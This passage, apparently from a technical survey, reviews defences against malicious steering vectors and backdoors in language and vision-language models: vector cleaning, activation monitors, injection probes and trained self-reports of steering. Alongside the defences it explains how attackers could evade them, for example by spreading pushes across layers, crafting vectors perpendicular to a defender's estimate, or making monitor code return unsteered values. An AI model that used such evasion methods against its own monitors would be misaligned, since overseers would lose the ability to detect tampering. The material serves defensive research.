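| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction closed about 13%, 45% and 15% of the gap between steered and unsteered models, compared with 82% for the poisoned vectors. Some of this difference comes from the choice of baseline. Aidakhmetov and colleagues measured recovery relative to a clean vector, which may itself do some harm, while Li and Kasneci measured it relative to a model with no steering.

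The vectors also differ. An attacker who optimises a vector for alignment with r puts most of its harmful effect along r, where the defender can find it. The side effects of a self-awareness vector are unintended, so they may not lie along any direction the defender has measured. The requests were also harder in the other two studies, where most conditions added a jailbreak, whereas the poisoning study used plain harmful requests. A jailbreak already makes the model more likely to comply, so a smaller remaining effect from the vector may be enough to make it do so.

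Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why a harmful effect survives the subtraction. Refusal may depend on several directions, in which case a vector perpendicular to one can still oppose the others. Later layers may also turn the remaining vector back into a push against refusal, since the subtraction only guarantees a zero component along the refusal direction at the layer where the vector is added.

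Cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted a vector's effect well, yet removing the vector's component along that direction helped little. This may be because vectors that oppose the measured refusal direction also tend to oppose other refusal directions that the defender has not measured. The similarity would then be a useful warning sign even though most of the harm came from the unmeasured directions.

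Subtraction also removes the protective effect of vectors that happen to point towards refusal, unless the defender subtracts only when v·r is positive. Keeping that effect is not always desirable, though. One such vector in the audit, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models.

### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci call their method CAST, for Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering. It starts from a random direction, subtracts that direction from the steering vector, and scales the result back to the original length. It then runs the steered model on three sets of prompts and adjusts the direction, over and over:

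- On harmful prompts, some of them inside jailbreak templates, it raises the probability of refusal words such as "cannot" towards the unsteered model's level or above.
- On prompts about the intended behaviour, it keeps the model's output close to what the original vector produced.
- On harmless prompts, it keeps refusal words from becoming more likely than in the unsteered model.

The first is the goal and the other two are limits. When the direction violates a limit, the method automatically gives that limit more weight. Without the limits, the method can reduce attack success by making the model refuse more prompts, including harmless ones. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for Llama's corrigibility vector, attack success fell slightly below the unsteered level, but refusals of harmless prompts rose by 50 points.

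With the limits in place, average attack success across the three behaviours never rose more than 4.6 points above the unsteered model's. This held at every tested strength and under every jailbreak, including three automated attacks that were not used in the learning. Some individual cases were worse. For Llama's corrigibility vector at the highest strength, attack success under one template was still 12.5 points above the unsteered level, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

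After cleaning, the vectors' intended effect averaged 105% of its original strength on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. On borderline harmless prompts, the refusal rate was at most 3.2 points higher than the unsteered model's.

In more than two-thirds of the combinations of model, strength and attack, the cleaned vector left the model safer than it had been without steering. Removing a harmful component would not obviously do this, but removing a learned direction may also add a push towards refusal. Suppose the anti-refusal direction is (1, 0) and the steering vector v is (0, 1), which has no anti-refusal component. If the learned direction is (0.6, 0.8), removing v's component along it leaves (−0.48, 0.36), and the negative first coordinate pushes the model towards refusal.

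This can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the sign of such a vector would make the model refuse less, but on Qwen2.5-7B the cleaned vectors lowered attack success under most jailbreaks with either sign. Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a vector is largely separable from the useful part. Their results support this for practical purposes, but the learned direction seems to do more than isolate the harmful part.

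In these results, removing a single refusal direction was enough if the method fitted that direction to the steering vector. On Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking vector, removing two learned directions lowered attack success slightly more than removing one, but it also eliminated more than half of the intended effect. Removing four or eight did not improve safety further.

The drawback is that each steering vector needs its own learned direction. The directions learned for different behaviours on the same model had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. A sycophancy vector raised attack success 10.6 points above the unsteered model. When Li and Kasneci averaged three of the directions and removed the average from that vector, the increase fell to 4.7 points. Removing the direction learned for the vector itself brought attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered model. Even a vector for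 shorter answers, which has no apparent connection with safety, raised attack success by 8 points until the researchers removed the direction learned for it.

Learning a direction took about 90 minutes on one data-centre GPU for the two smaller models and two hours for the larger one. Learning one also requires several thousand suitable prompts. Once the defender has r, a plain projection takes one line of arithmetic, and the same r works for every vector at that layer. A site that hosts thousands of vectors could easily run the projection on all of them, but using CAST would be considerably more expensive.

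It is unclear whether CAST would do better than the projection against a deliberate attacker. Li and Kasneci tested it with jailbreaks that attacked the model through its prompts, and the steering vectors were not malicious. An attacker who knew about CAST could try to make the harmful part of a vector inseparable from the advertised part, so that removing the harmful part would also remove the advertised one.

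Both methods also check only for weakened refusal. A vector poisoned to promote a brand, as in Yan and colleagues' advertising experiments, might still promote it after either method is applied. To prevent this, the defender would have to suspect advertising and know which direction or prompts to test.

### Estimating the direction when images are present

All the cleaning experiments above used text-only models. In a vision-language model, an r estimated from text alone may be less accurate.

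Briglia and colleagues compared two ways of measuring a refusal direction in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. One used written instructions alone, and the other attached the same plain black image to every instruction. They then added each direction to the model as it answered harmless questions about pictures, and counted refusals. On one set of questions, at the same strength setting, LLaVA refused 64.8% of them with the text-only direction and 98.7% with the direction measured using the black image.

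That is the largest gap at this setting. On a second set of questions, LLaVA refused 92.3% of the time with the text-only direction and 99.8% with the other. Qwen3-VL refused at least 98.5% of the time with either direction.

A gap at one strength setting could also arise because one vector is longer, even if both point the same way. This may be the main reason for Qwen3-VL's gap, since the text-only direction did much worse at half strength (about 60% refusals against 100%) but nearly caught up at full strength. Length does not explain LLaVA's result on the first set of questions, where none of the seven strengths that Briglia and colleagues tried took the text-only direction above 64.8%. The direction itself must have been less suitable in that case.

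The experiment measured how well a direction causes refusal, not how well removing it cleans a vector, but it still gives a defender reason to worry about the accuracy of r. Suppose r has a cosine similarity of c with the true anti-refusal direction, and the rest of the steering vector is perpendicular to both. Removing the vector's component along r then removes a share c² of the harmful push and leaves 1 − c². About 10% of the push remains at c = 0.95, and 36% remains at c = 0.8.

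An attacker who knows the defender's estimate can do better still by making a vector exactly perpendicular to it. The projection leaves this vector unchanged, but its cosine similarity with the true direction can be as high as √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true direction. That limit is about 0.31 at c = 0.95 and 0.6 at c = 0.8. The poisoned vectors in Aidakhmetov and colleagues' text-only experiments caused damage at similarities of 0.22 to 0.59. Whether an attacker could reach the limit with a few inconspicuous edits to the example texts is untested, but a defender would be wise to keep the exact estimate private.

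Other results are more encouraging, and suggest that directions estimated from text alone can carry over to multimodal inputs. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) measured refusal directions separately for different kinds of input in three multimodal models and found them highly aligned, especially at the final layer. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) took directions from harmful text and added them to Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Many of these directions made the models substantially more likely to refuse risky image-text combinations that they had previously answered.

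So the refusal direction is at least partly shared between text and images, but part of a text-only estimate may have nothing to do with safety. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the text-only refusal direction overlapped with the activation shift caused by a harmless image in all 15 configurations tested. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) warns that image-specific features can line up with the refusal direction whether or not the input is safe. A defender who screens vectors by their similarity to a text-only refusal direction could therefore reject some because they reflect the presence of an image.

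Attaching a neutral image to every prompt, as Briglia and colleagues did, is an easy precaution. The defender can then check the estimated vector by adding it to the model and seeing whether refusals change on questions about real pictures. Knowing how often the model refuses without the vector also helps. *MMAligner* (2026) found that LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT refused fewer than 5% of harmful requests that came with an image. On a model that refuses so rarely, a poisoned vector and a cleaned one could give nearly the same attack success rate, so comparing them would be a poor test of the cleaning.

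## Detecting an injected direction from unusual activations

A defender can clean a steering vector only if they have it. When an attacker hides the addition in a model's code or causes the shift with a crafted image, the defender has no separate vector to edit, but the shift is still present in the model's activations. An activation monitor can look for it by learning the activations that ordinary inputs produce and flagging inputs whose activations differ too much. In a July 2026 test on two vision-language models, one such monitor detected 92% of attacks on the first model and 100% on the second. It also flagged about 10% and 3% of clean inputs, respectively, which is far too many for a service with many users and few attackers.

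### Unusual activations and harmful inputs

An activation is out-of-distribution if it is unlike those the model computes on ordinary inputs. *Why Steering Works* (2026), a study of language models, assumes that ordinary activations lie close to a thin surface in activation space. Steering pushes activations off this surface, and the further they go, the less reliably later layers can process them. This would explain why steering too strongly produces gibberish.

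Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a related result for text models in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model with a limited context window has a finite number of possible prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many points in the continuous activation space. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the model was initialised and trained, a steered activation matches none of these points with probability 1.

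The researchers also tested three text-only models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. An existing algorithm reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but always failed at the first token on steered ones.

The proof by Mishra and colleagues does not give a defender a working detector, because a steered activation can differ only slightly from one that a prompt could produce. They leave the size of this difference to later work, and their proof does not cover models that store numbers in only a few bits. In most of their tests, the nearest match to a steered activation was still the token in the prompt. Shifts from a crafted input can look more normal than direct injections, because the model computes those activations itself.

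A monitor measures how unusual an activation is, but the defender wants to know whether the input is harmful. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports tests of JailDAM, a detector fitted only to harmless inputs. When the harmless test inputs resembled the ones it had learned from, 95% of the inputs it flagged were real attacks. This share fell to 57% when the researchers added harmless inputs of less familiar kinds, including questions about medical images. JailDAM reads the output of a separate image-text model rather than the activations of the model it protects, but any detector that learns only what is normal could make the same mistake.

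Two detectors that read the activations of LLaVA-1.6 failed to catch conversations that build up to a harmful request through turns that each look harmless. Both detectors improved sharply after the researchers added five to ten examples to the training data.

Deliberate steering by an operator can also cause false alarms. If an operator adds a vector to make a model more formal, a monitor fitted to the unsteered model will register the activations as unusual. The operator would have to refit the monitor with the vector switched on.

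### How far a push stands out

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give a formula for how easily a detector could notice an added vector. They derived it to explain why text-only models might learn to report steering themselves, but the same statistics apply to an outside monitor:

SNR = a·√(v'Σ⁻¹v)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the steering push with the natural variation in activations in the same direction. The steering vector is v, its strength is a, and v' is the transpose of v, meaning v written as a row. Σ is the covariance matrix of ordinary activations, which describes how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse.

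Suppose activations have two numbers that vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 0.25. For a push of one unit along the first axis, v = (1, 0) and

v'Σ⁻¹v = 1²/4 + 0²/0.25 = 0.25, so SNR = √0.25 = 0.5

For a push of one unit along the second axis, v = (0, 1) and

v'Σ⁻¹v = 0²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 4, so SNR = √4 = 2

The two pushes have the same length, but the second has four times the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) because activations normally vary less along the second axis. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector would catch about 3% of pushes with an SNR of 0.5 and 37% with an SNR of 2. Catching 90% requires an SNR of about 3.6, which corresponds to a push of 7.2 units along the first axis or 1.8 along the second.

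The formula comes from the best possible detector under certain assumptions. For an activation h, this detector computes the score

s = v'Σ⁻¹(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation to expect for that kind of prompt. Without steering, s averages 0 and has a variance of v'Σ⁻¹v. Steering raises the average to a·v'Σ⁻¹v and leaves the variance unchanged. Dividing the rise in the average by the standard deviation, √(v'Σ⁻¹v), gives the SNR.

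The derivation assumes that activations follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance for every prompt, and that the detector knows μ, v and a. Not knowing the strength a matters little, because the same score works for any positive strength. An accurate μ is harder to get, because the average activation depends on the prompt. A defender with a clean copy of the model could run the prompt through it, but could then compare the two sets of activations directly and would hardly need the statistical test.

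Detection is much harder when the defender doesn't know the direction v. The defender can then measure only the overall distance from normal, usually with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations along axes where activations vary little. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, under the same Gaussian assumptions, the squared distance for a clean activation has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90. Steering raises the average by the square of the SNR, so an SNR of 2 adds only 4. The SNR would have to reach about 9.5 to raise the average by one standard deviation.

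Real activations also may not be Gaussian. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fitted detectors to trusted data from language models and tried both the Mahalanobis distance and scores that make weaker assumptions. One of these, the local outlier factor, compares the density of activations around a given activation with the density around its neighbours.

Given this formula, an attacker might avoid detection by pushing along a direction in which activations already vary a lot. The refusal direction may be one of these when a service receives both harmful and harmless requests, since activations for the two kinds differ along it by definition. A monitor fitted to mixed traffic would then be less likely to flag a push towards refusal than one fitted only to harmless requests. However, the attacker can only use directions that also produce the behaviour they want.

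### Following activations from layer to layer

In July 2026, Briglia and colleagues built a monitor that measures how much the activations change direction from one layer to the next. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar activations, since each layer adds its output to a running total, but a vector added between them can cause a sudden change in direction. The monitor works without knowledge of the attacker's direction or trigger.

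For example, suppose a layer normally changes the activation from (10, 0) to (10, 1). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.995. If an attacker also adds (0, 5), the activation becomes (10, 6) and the similarity drops to 0.857.

The monitor computes this similarity for every pair of successive layers. In BLIP, the image-retrieval model, this gives 12 numbers for the text side. Qwen3-VL has 36 transitions between layers, and the researchers measured each in three ways: over all the tokens joined into one long list, the average of the tokens, and the last token alone. This gives 108 numbers per input, far fewer than the thousands in a single activation.

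An isolation forest, which is a collection of random decision trees, then learns from clean inputs alone which values of these numbers are normal. Each tree picks one of the numbers at random and splits the clean inputs at a random value, then splits each group again in the same way. Unusual inputs take fewer splits to separate from the rest than typical ones do. A new input follows the splits down each tree, and the fewer it passes through on average, the more anomalous its score.

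The last step is to choose a threshold using clean inputs that were not used to fit the forest, so the defender never needs an example of the attack. For BLIP, Briglia and colleagues aimed for a 10% false-positive rate. For Qwen3-VL, they set the threshold on 500 clean inputs and measured the false-positive rate on another 500.

The researchers tested the monitor on one attack per model. The BLIP attack changed whether men or women appeared at the top of the search results, and the Qwen3-VL attack made the model refuse harmless questions.

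| | BLIP retrieval | Qwen3-VL refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| False-positive rate | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Trigger ranked as the main cause | 1,410 of 1,500 (94.0%) | 499 of 500 (99.8%) |
| Alert gone after removing the top-ranked word | 1,318 of 1,500 (about 88%) | 491 of 500 (98.2%) |

The false-positive rate for Qwen3-VL is based on 13 alerts in 500 clean inputs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 4.4%.

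The lower half of the table covers tracing. Briglia and colleagues say that an alert alone proves only that a model's activations on that input were inconsistent with the clean ones, not that the model has a backdoor. They therefore estimated how much each word contributed to the anomaly score, removed the top-ranked word and ran the monitor again. The trigger was "image" or "images" for Qwen3-VL, and a word containing a Cyrillic "o", which looks identical to the Latin letter, for BLIP. (Their description of the retrieval attack gives "male" and "female" as triggers, so the monitor test seems to have used a variant.) The monitor had flagged only 1,386 of the BLIP attacks, and removing the top-ranked word cancelled about 95% of those alerts.

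### False alarms at realistic attack rates

At the attack rate in the earlier example, about 100 attacks in a million requests, the Qwen3-VL monitor would catch all 100 but raise about 26,000 false alarms, so about one alert in 260 would be a real attack. The BLIP monitor would raise about 92 true alarms and 99,000 false ones.

For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. The defender can make the threshold stricter, but the monitor would then miss more attacks, and the experiment did not measure how many more. A test on 500 clean inputs is also too small to confirm such a low rate, because the true rate could be as high as 0.6% even if none of them caused an alert. The defender would need about 30,000 clean inputs with no false alarms to be reasonably confident that the rate is 0.01% or lower.

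The harm from false alarms depends on what the operator does with an alert. Blocking every flagged request would turn away 26,000 legitimate users to stop 100 attacks. False alarms matter less to an operator who wants to find out whether the model is compromised, because steering logic in the code is permanent and one confirmed alert is enough to withdraw the model.

Tracing could make that search manageable. The operator could count how many alerts trace back to each word, and 100 alerts about the same Cyrillic letter would probably stand out among 26,000 others spread over ordinary vocabulary. An attacker could make this harder by choosing a common trigger such as "image". The operator could also automatically remove the top-ranked word from each flagged request and check whether the model then answers normally instead of refusing. Briglia and colleagues tested tracing only on attacked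 inputs, so it is unclear which words false alarms would trace back to.

### How an attacker could weaken the signal

Briglia and colleagues calibrated and tested the monitor on some of their attacks, which add the whole vector at a single layer. They did not test it on their other attacks, such as making a model name the wrong car brand, or on any part of an image generator. The same similarities would be easy to compute in a text encoder. A denoiser would need a different definition of normal activations, since its input changes from mostly noise to a nearly finished image as it runs.

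The monitor's designers say an adaptive attacker could add a smaller vector at each of several layers. In the two-number example, adding (0, 1) at each of five layers gives the same total as adding (0, 5) at once, but the similarity at each transition is then about 0.98, much closer to the normal 0.995 than to 0.857. They say the attacker could also optimise the added vector so that successive layers stay similar while the model's behaviour still changes. Neither attack has a measured success rate against the monitor.

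Spreading the push across layers does not reduce its total, so a second monitor that checks where the activations end up, rather than how sharply they turn at each layer, might still detect it. The attacker would then have to evade both monitors and still produce the intended behaviour, which is harder but may be possible.

An attacker who controls the model's code might also evade the monitor without changing the steering vector. If the monitor gets its activations from a function in the publisher's package, that function could return the unsteered values. The defender should therefore read the activations with separate code, or at least check that the monitor receives the same values that later layers use.

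### How a near-perfect score can mislead

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In June 2026, Li, Fan and Zhuang showed in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* that an activation detector can have an AUC very close to 1 without detecting what it is named for.

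Researchers studied prompt injection against computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by looking at screenshots and choosing what to click or type. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell whether a step contained a planted instruction. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 80 recorded web tasks with one planted instruction each, training the probe on 48 tasks and testing it on 20.

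When the instruction appeared as a banner on the screenshot, the probe's AUC was 0.998. At a threshold that caught 95% of the banners, it flagged only 0.5% of clean steps. But the clean screenshots had no banner, so the probe could have learned to recognise banners instead of malicious instructions.

Li, Fan and Zhuang changed the banner's content but kept its position, size, font and colour. They then ran the probe on the new screenshots without retraining it.

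| Banner content | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary interface instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe distinguished gibberish from clean screenshots as well as it distinguished attacks from them, but it could not distinguish gibberish from attacks. Most of the 0.998 therefore seems to come from the presence of text in a banner. The probe may also have learned something about meaning, since it scored the malicious banner higher than the ordinary instruction in 18 of 20 pairs. The experiment is too small to settle this, with only five different ordinary instructions. The gibberish also kept the attacks' punctuation and capitalisation, which the probe might have detected.

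The probe's AUC was only 0.705 when the instruction was in the page's underlying text and 0.771 when it was in the output of a software tool. A classifier with no access to the activations had an AUC of 1.000 on both, using four numbers: the step number, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The last number is enough to identify an attack, because planting text always lengthens the prompt. A real defender has no clean version, so this is not a usable detector, but it shows that a classifier could pass the test without any information about what the instruction says. When the researchers compared planted instructions with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probe tended to score the harmless text higher.

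Another limitation is that the labels record whether an instruction was present, not whether the agent obeyed it. A probe that matched them perfectly could still flag instructions the agent would have ignored.

The July 2026 test of the layer-to-layer monitor has a similar weakness. All of its attacked inputs contained the trigger word, and none of its clean inputs did. The word makes the model add a steering vector, so removing the word also removes the vector, and the tracing results do not show which of the two caused an alert. A Cyrillic letter inside an English word might by itself disturb the activations of an untampered BLIP enough to cause an alert.

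The missing control is to run the triggered inputs through the untampered model. If the monitor raises no alerts there, the added vector must have caused the original ones. This would probably happen with Qwen3-VL, where "image" is an ordinary word and the vector was strong enough to cause a refusal every time.

The clean Qwen3-VL inputs were all harmless questions, so the monitor may have learned to treat any refusal as abnormal. Testing it on harmful requests that the untampered model refuses would check this. Adding random vectors of the same length would also show whether the monitor responds to any added vector or only to some directions. Responding to any added vector would be useful on a model that nobody is supposed to steer.

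### Other monitors for vision-language models

Researchers have built several other activation monitors for vision-language models, mostly to catch jailbreaks and planted instructions. They tested these monitors on malicious prompts and pictures rather than on vectors added inside the model, so the detection rates do not apply to hidden steering logic. The results are still evidence of how hard it is to keep false positives low.

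*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* tries to solve the problem of unusual but harmless inputs by also learning what attacks look like. Its score is

score = (distance to the nearest harmless group) − (distance to the nearest attack group)

Suppose a medical question is at a distance of 10 from the nearest harmless group and 14 from the nearest attack group. Its score is 10 − 14 = −4, so the detector treats it as harmless. An attack at a distance of 9 from the nearest harmless group and 3 from the nearest attack group scores 9 − 3 = 6. A detector that measured only the distance to the nearest harmless group would have rated the medical question slightly more suspicious than the attack.

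The researchers tested two versions, one using the Mahalanobis distance and the other using the distance to similar past examples. Half the test inputs were attacks, some of a type absent from the training data. On LLaVA-1.6, the best AUCs were 0.986 for the Mahalanobis version and 0.977 for the other. At the thresholds they chose, however, the Mahalanobis version caught 97.2% of attacks with 15.2% false positives, and the other caught 94.1% with 10.1%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false-positive rates ranged from about 18% to 25%, depending on the version and layer. HiddenDetect, an earlier monitor that also uses activations, had false-positive rates of 16.8% on LLaVA and 37.3% on Qwen.

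They note that real traffic is mostly harmless and that an operator could choose a threshold with fewer than 1% false positives. They expect detection to remain high at that threshold because the AUC is high. This is plausible but not certain, since the AUC averages over all thresholds and the strictest ones contribute little to it. The detector added at most 5.5% to the model's input-processing time, and it produces its result before the model begins to answer.

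A defender could adapt this approach to injected directions by adding vectors to their own copy of the model and using the results as attack examples. It would probably work best against directions similar to the ones the defender tried.

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) and *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) include an attack closer to direction injection, in which an attacker adjusts an image's pixels until the model produces unsafe content. Both papers measure detection by AUC, from which an operator cannot work out how many false alarms to expect at a particular threshold.

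In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) developed a detector on three small vision-language models and then applied it to Gemma-4-E2B, which they had not used when choosing the detector's main settings. Adjusting only the threshold raised the F1 score from 0.62 to 0.79 on text and from 0.68 to 0.98 on images. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. The right threshold depended on the model, input type and data, so an operator who switches models would have to recalibrate the detector.

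## Training a model to report that it is being steered

A defender could train a language model to report, when asked, whether somebody has added a vector to its activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa call this ability steering awareness and taught it to seven text-only models. The best one reported 95.5% of injections, with no false alarms in the main test. But steering worked more often on the trained models than on the originals.

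Suppose an attacker adds a vector for "Milan" while a model answers a question about the capital of Italy. The model might report that an injection took place (detection), name Milan as the injected concept (identification), or still answer "Rome" (resistance). A model can have some of these abilities without the others. An operator who only wants to know whether to withdraw a model needs detection, while a user who wants a correct answer needs resistance.

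### How the models learned to report an injection

Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors for 500 concepts, including "apple", "courage" and words in several languages. For each concept, they recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activations for 152 everyday words. During training, they added a vector about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, at the last token of a question about injected thoughts.

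In half the detection examples, the correct answer was to report the injection and name the concept. In a quarter, the question suggested a different concept from the one injected. The rest contained either random noise of the same length as a concept vector or no injection, and the correct answer was that there was nothing to report. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples to protect the model's other abilities. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. Training took about four hours per model on one data-centre GPU.

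The test used 121 new concepts at four strengths. Before training, the models reported between 0% and 8% of injections. Afterwards, Qwen 2.5 32B reported 95.5% and named 71.2% correctly, while Gemma 2 9B reported 90.8% and named 78.2% correctly. DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3 8B reported only 50% and 43%.

No model reported an injection on a clean input, but each evaluation had only 125 clean trials, so the true false-positive rate could still be about 2%. In a separate test on Gemma that varied the token where the vector was added, the reported false-positive rates were 4 to 6%.

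Other controls tested what Gemma's reports depended on. The model correctly ignored 94% of noise vectors, and it still named the injected concept 89% of the time when the question named a wrong one. Text about another concept earlier in the prompt cut correct answers to 70%. In those errors, the model failed to detect the injection rather than naming the wrong concept.

A defender also has to ask the model whether it is being steered while the vector is active. If hidden logic activates the vector only when a trigger is present, as in the work of Briglia and colleagues, a model asked without the trigger would correctly answer "no".

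### Which injections go unreported

The trained models often miss steering vectors that differ from the kind used in training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors by several other methods, scaled them to the same length, and measured how often a trained model reported them. The five methods whose vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.70 to 0.94 with the training kind gave detection rates from 64% to 96%. Vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most, had a similarity of 0.29 and a detection rate of 1%. Two related methods gave 3% and 9%.

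No method in the comparison fell between 0.29 and 0.70, so it is unclear where detection starts to fail. The comparison measured whether the model reported a vector but not whether the vector changed its behaviour, so some of the missed vectors may have been useless for an attack. An adaptive attacker could still exploit the result by searching for a vector that produces the intended behaviour and points away from the training vectors.

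*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested whether training on random noise would help small text-only models detect a broader range of injections. The models had to say which of ten sentences had received an injection. Those trained on noise did not learn anything that generalised, apparently because they overfitted to that particular kind of noise.

Detection also depends on the strength of the injection. Gemma reported no injections when the researchers added a concept vector at half its natural length, 56% at its full length and 94% at twice its length. The signal-to-noise formula for an outside detector predicts a similarly sharp rise. An attacker could stay below the threshold, but such a weak injection may not achieve much. In a later test on Qwen 2.5 32B, adding a vector for complying with harmful requests at four times the usual length of a concept vector raised the original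 model's compliance only from 1% to 2%.

The injection layer is harder for a defender to control, because an attacker who controls the code can choose an early one. When the researchers trained and tested Gemma with injections a quarter of the way through the layers, it reported an injection on every clean input. With injections from halfway onwards, it detected at least 95% of them. A second test on Gemma gives detection rates of 12% at a quarter depth and 87 to 91% from halfway. Llama 3 8B detected 35% at both a quarter and half depth, and 88% at two-thirds, although the main test gives 43% for the same model at that depth. Varying the layer during training might help, since in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* it did better than a fixed layer on every model.

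### What the training cost

Training Gemma to report steering made it much worse at other tasks. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

Because LoRA keeps its correction separate from the original weights, a defender can apply only part of it:

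W' = W + s·ΔW

Here W is the original weights, ΔW is the learned correction, and s is the share of the correction to apply. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried several values of s on Gemma.

| Gemma 2 9B | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections detected | 0% | 43% | 77% | 100% | 95% |
| MMLU score | 73.9% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 58.0% | 51.1% |
| GSM8K score | 82.8% | 78.1% | 66.5% | 33.2% | 13.0% |

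A share of 0.9 keeps full detection and recovers 7 points on MMLU and 20 on GSM8K, so the researchers consider it a favourable setting. But the model still loses more than half its score on GSM8K, a test of basic maths, which makes it hardly fit for general use. A share of 0.7 is more plausible, though the model then misses about a quarter of injections and still loses 16 points on GSM8K.

### Why detection did not bring resistance

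To measure resistance, Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five of the models 150 factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer, and averaged the results over six steering strengths.

| Text-only model | Detection after training | Steered to the wrong answer, original model | Steered to the wrong answer, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
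| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer, by 4 to 25 points. The researchers suggest that detection training may increase susceptibility, noting that Gemma, a strong detector, had the largest rise. The other models do not show this pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 85.5% of injections and had the smallest rise, while DeepSeek detected only half and had a rise nearly three times as large.

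Part of the increase also comes from how the test counts failures. It counts only answers that give the targeted wrong answer, which excludes gibberish. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent, so more of their answers could count as failures. The original's incoherent answers are not evidence that it resisted steering.

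They also gave Qwen 2.5 32B 100 harmful requests while adding the compliance vector.

| Strength | Original model complied | Trained model complied | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1% | 23% | 22 |
| 4 | 2% | 34% | 32 |
| 8 | 4% | 37% | 33 |
| 16 | 13% | 49% | 36 |
| 32 | 19% | 55% | 36 |

One of two explanations Fonseca Rivera and Africa give for these results is that the model produces its report separately from its other answers, so the information never helps to counteract the steering. Their study of Gemma's layers supports this. As an injected vector passes through the later layers, the change it causes in the activations turns towards a direction shared by all the concepts. The cosine similarity with that direction rises from about 0.2 where the vector enters to about 0.75 at the final layer. They then predicted the final change from the vector and added it at the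 last layer, skipping the layers between. The model was as likely to report an injection as under ordinary steering (probability 0.503 compared with 0.502).

The model therefore needs only a signal at the end of its computation to report steering, which is too late to correct the earlier steps. This explains why the trained models gained no resistance, but not why they became worse.

The researchers point to damage from the fine-tuning itself to explain why the trained model does worse under steering, and the results on harmful requests allow a rough test. Without any steering, the trained model already complied 22 percentage points more often than the original, which must be damage. That accounts for about two-thirds of the gap under steering. The other 10 to 14 points may not reflect greater sensitivity to the vector, because a model that is already close to complying needs less of a push.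 At the highest steering strength, the original model's odds of complying rose about 23-fold, compared with about 4-fold for the trained model. The 23-fold figure is very approximate because the original's 1% compliance rate without steering is a single answer. Damage alone could therefore account for the whole result on harmful requests.

A better test would be to give the same models an equal amount of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, without injections, and then steer them. If they became just as easy to steer, detection training would not be the cause. Either way, Fonseca Rivera and Africa expect that resistance will need its own training objective.

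### Models with no detection training

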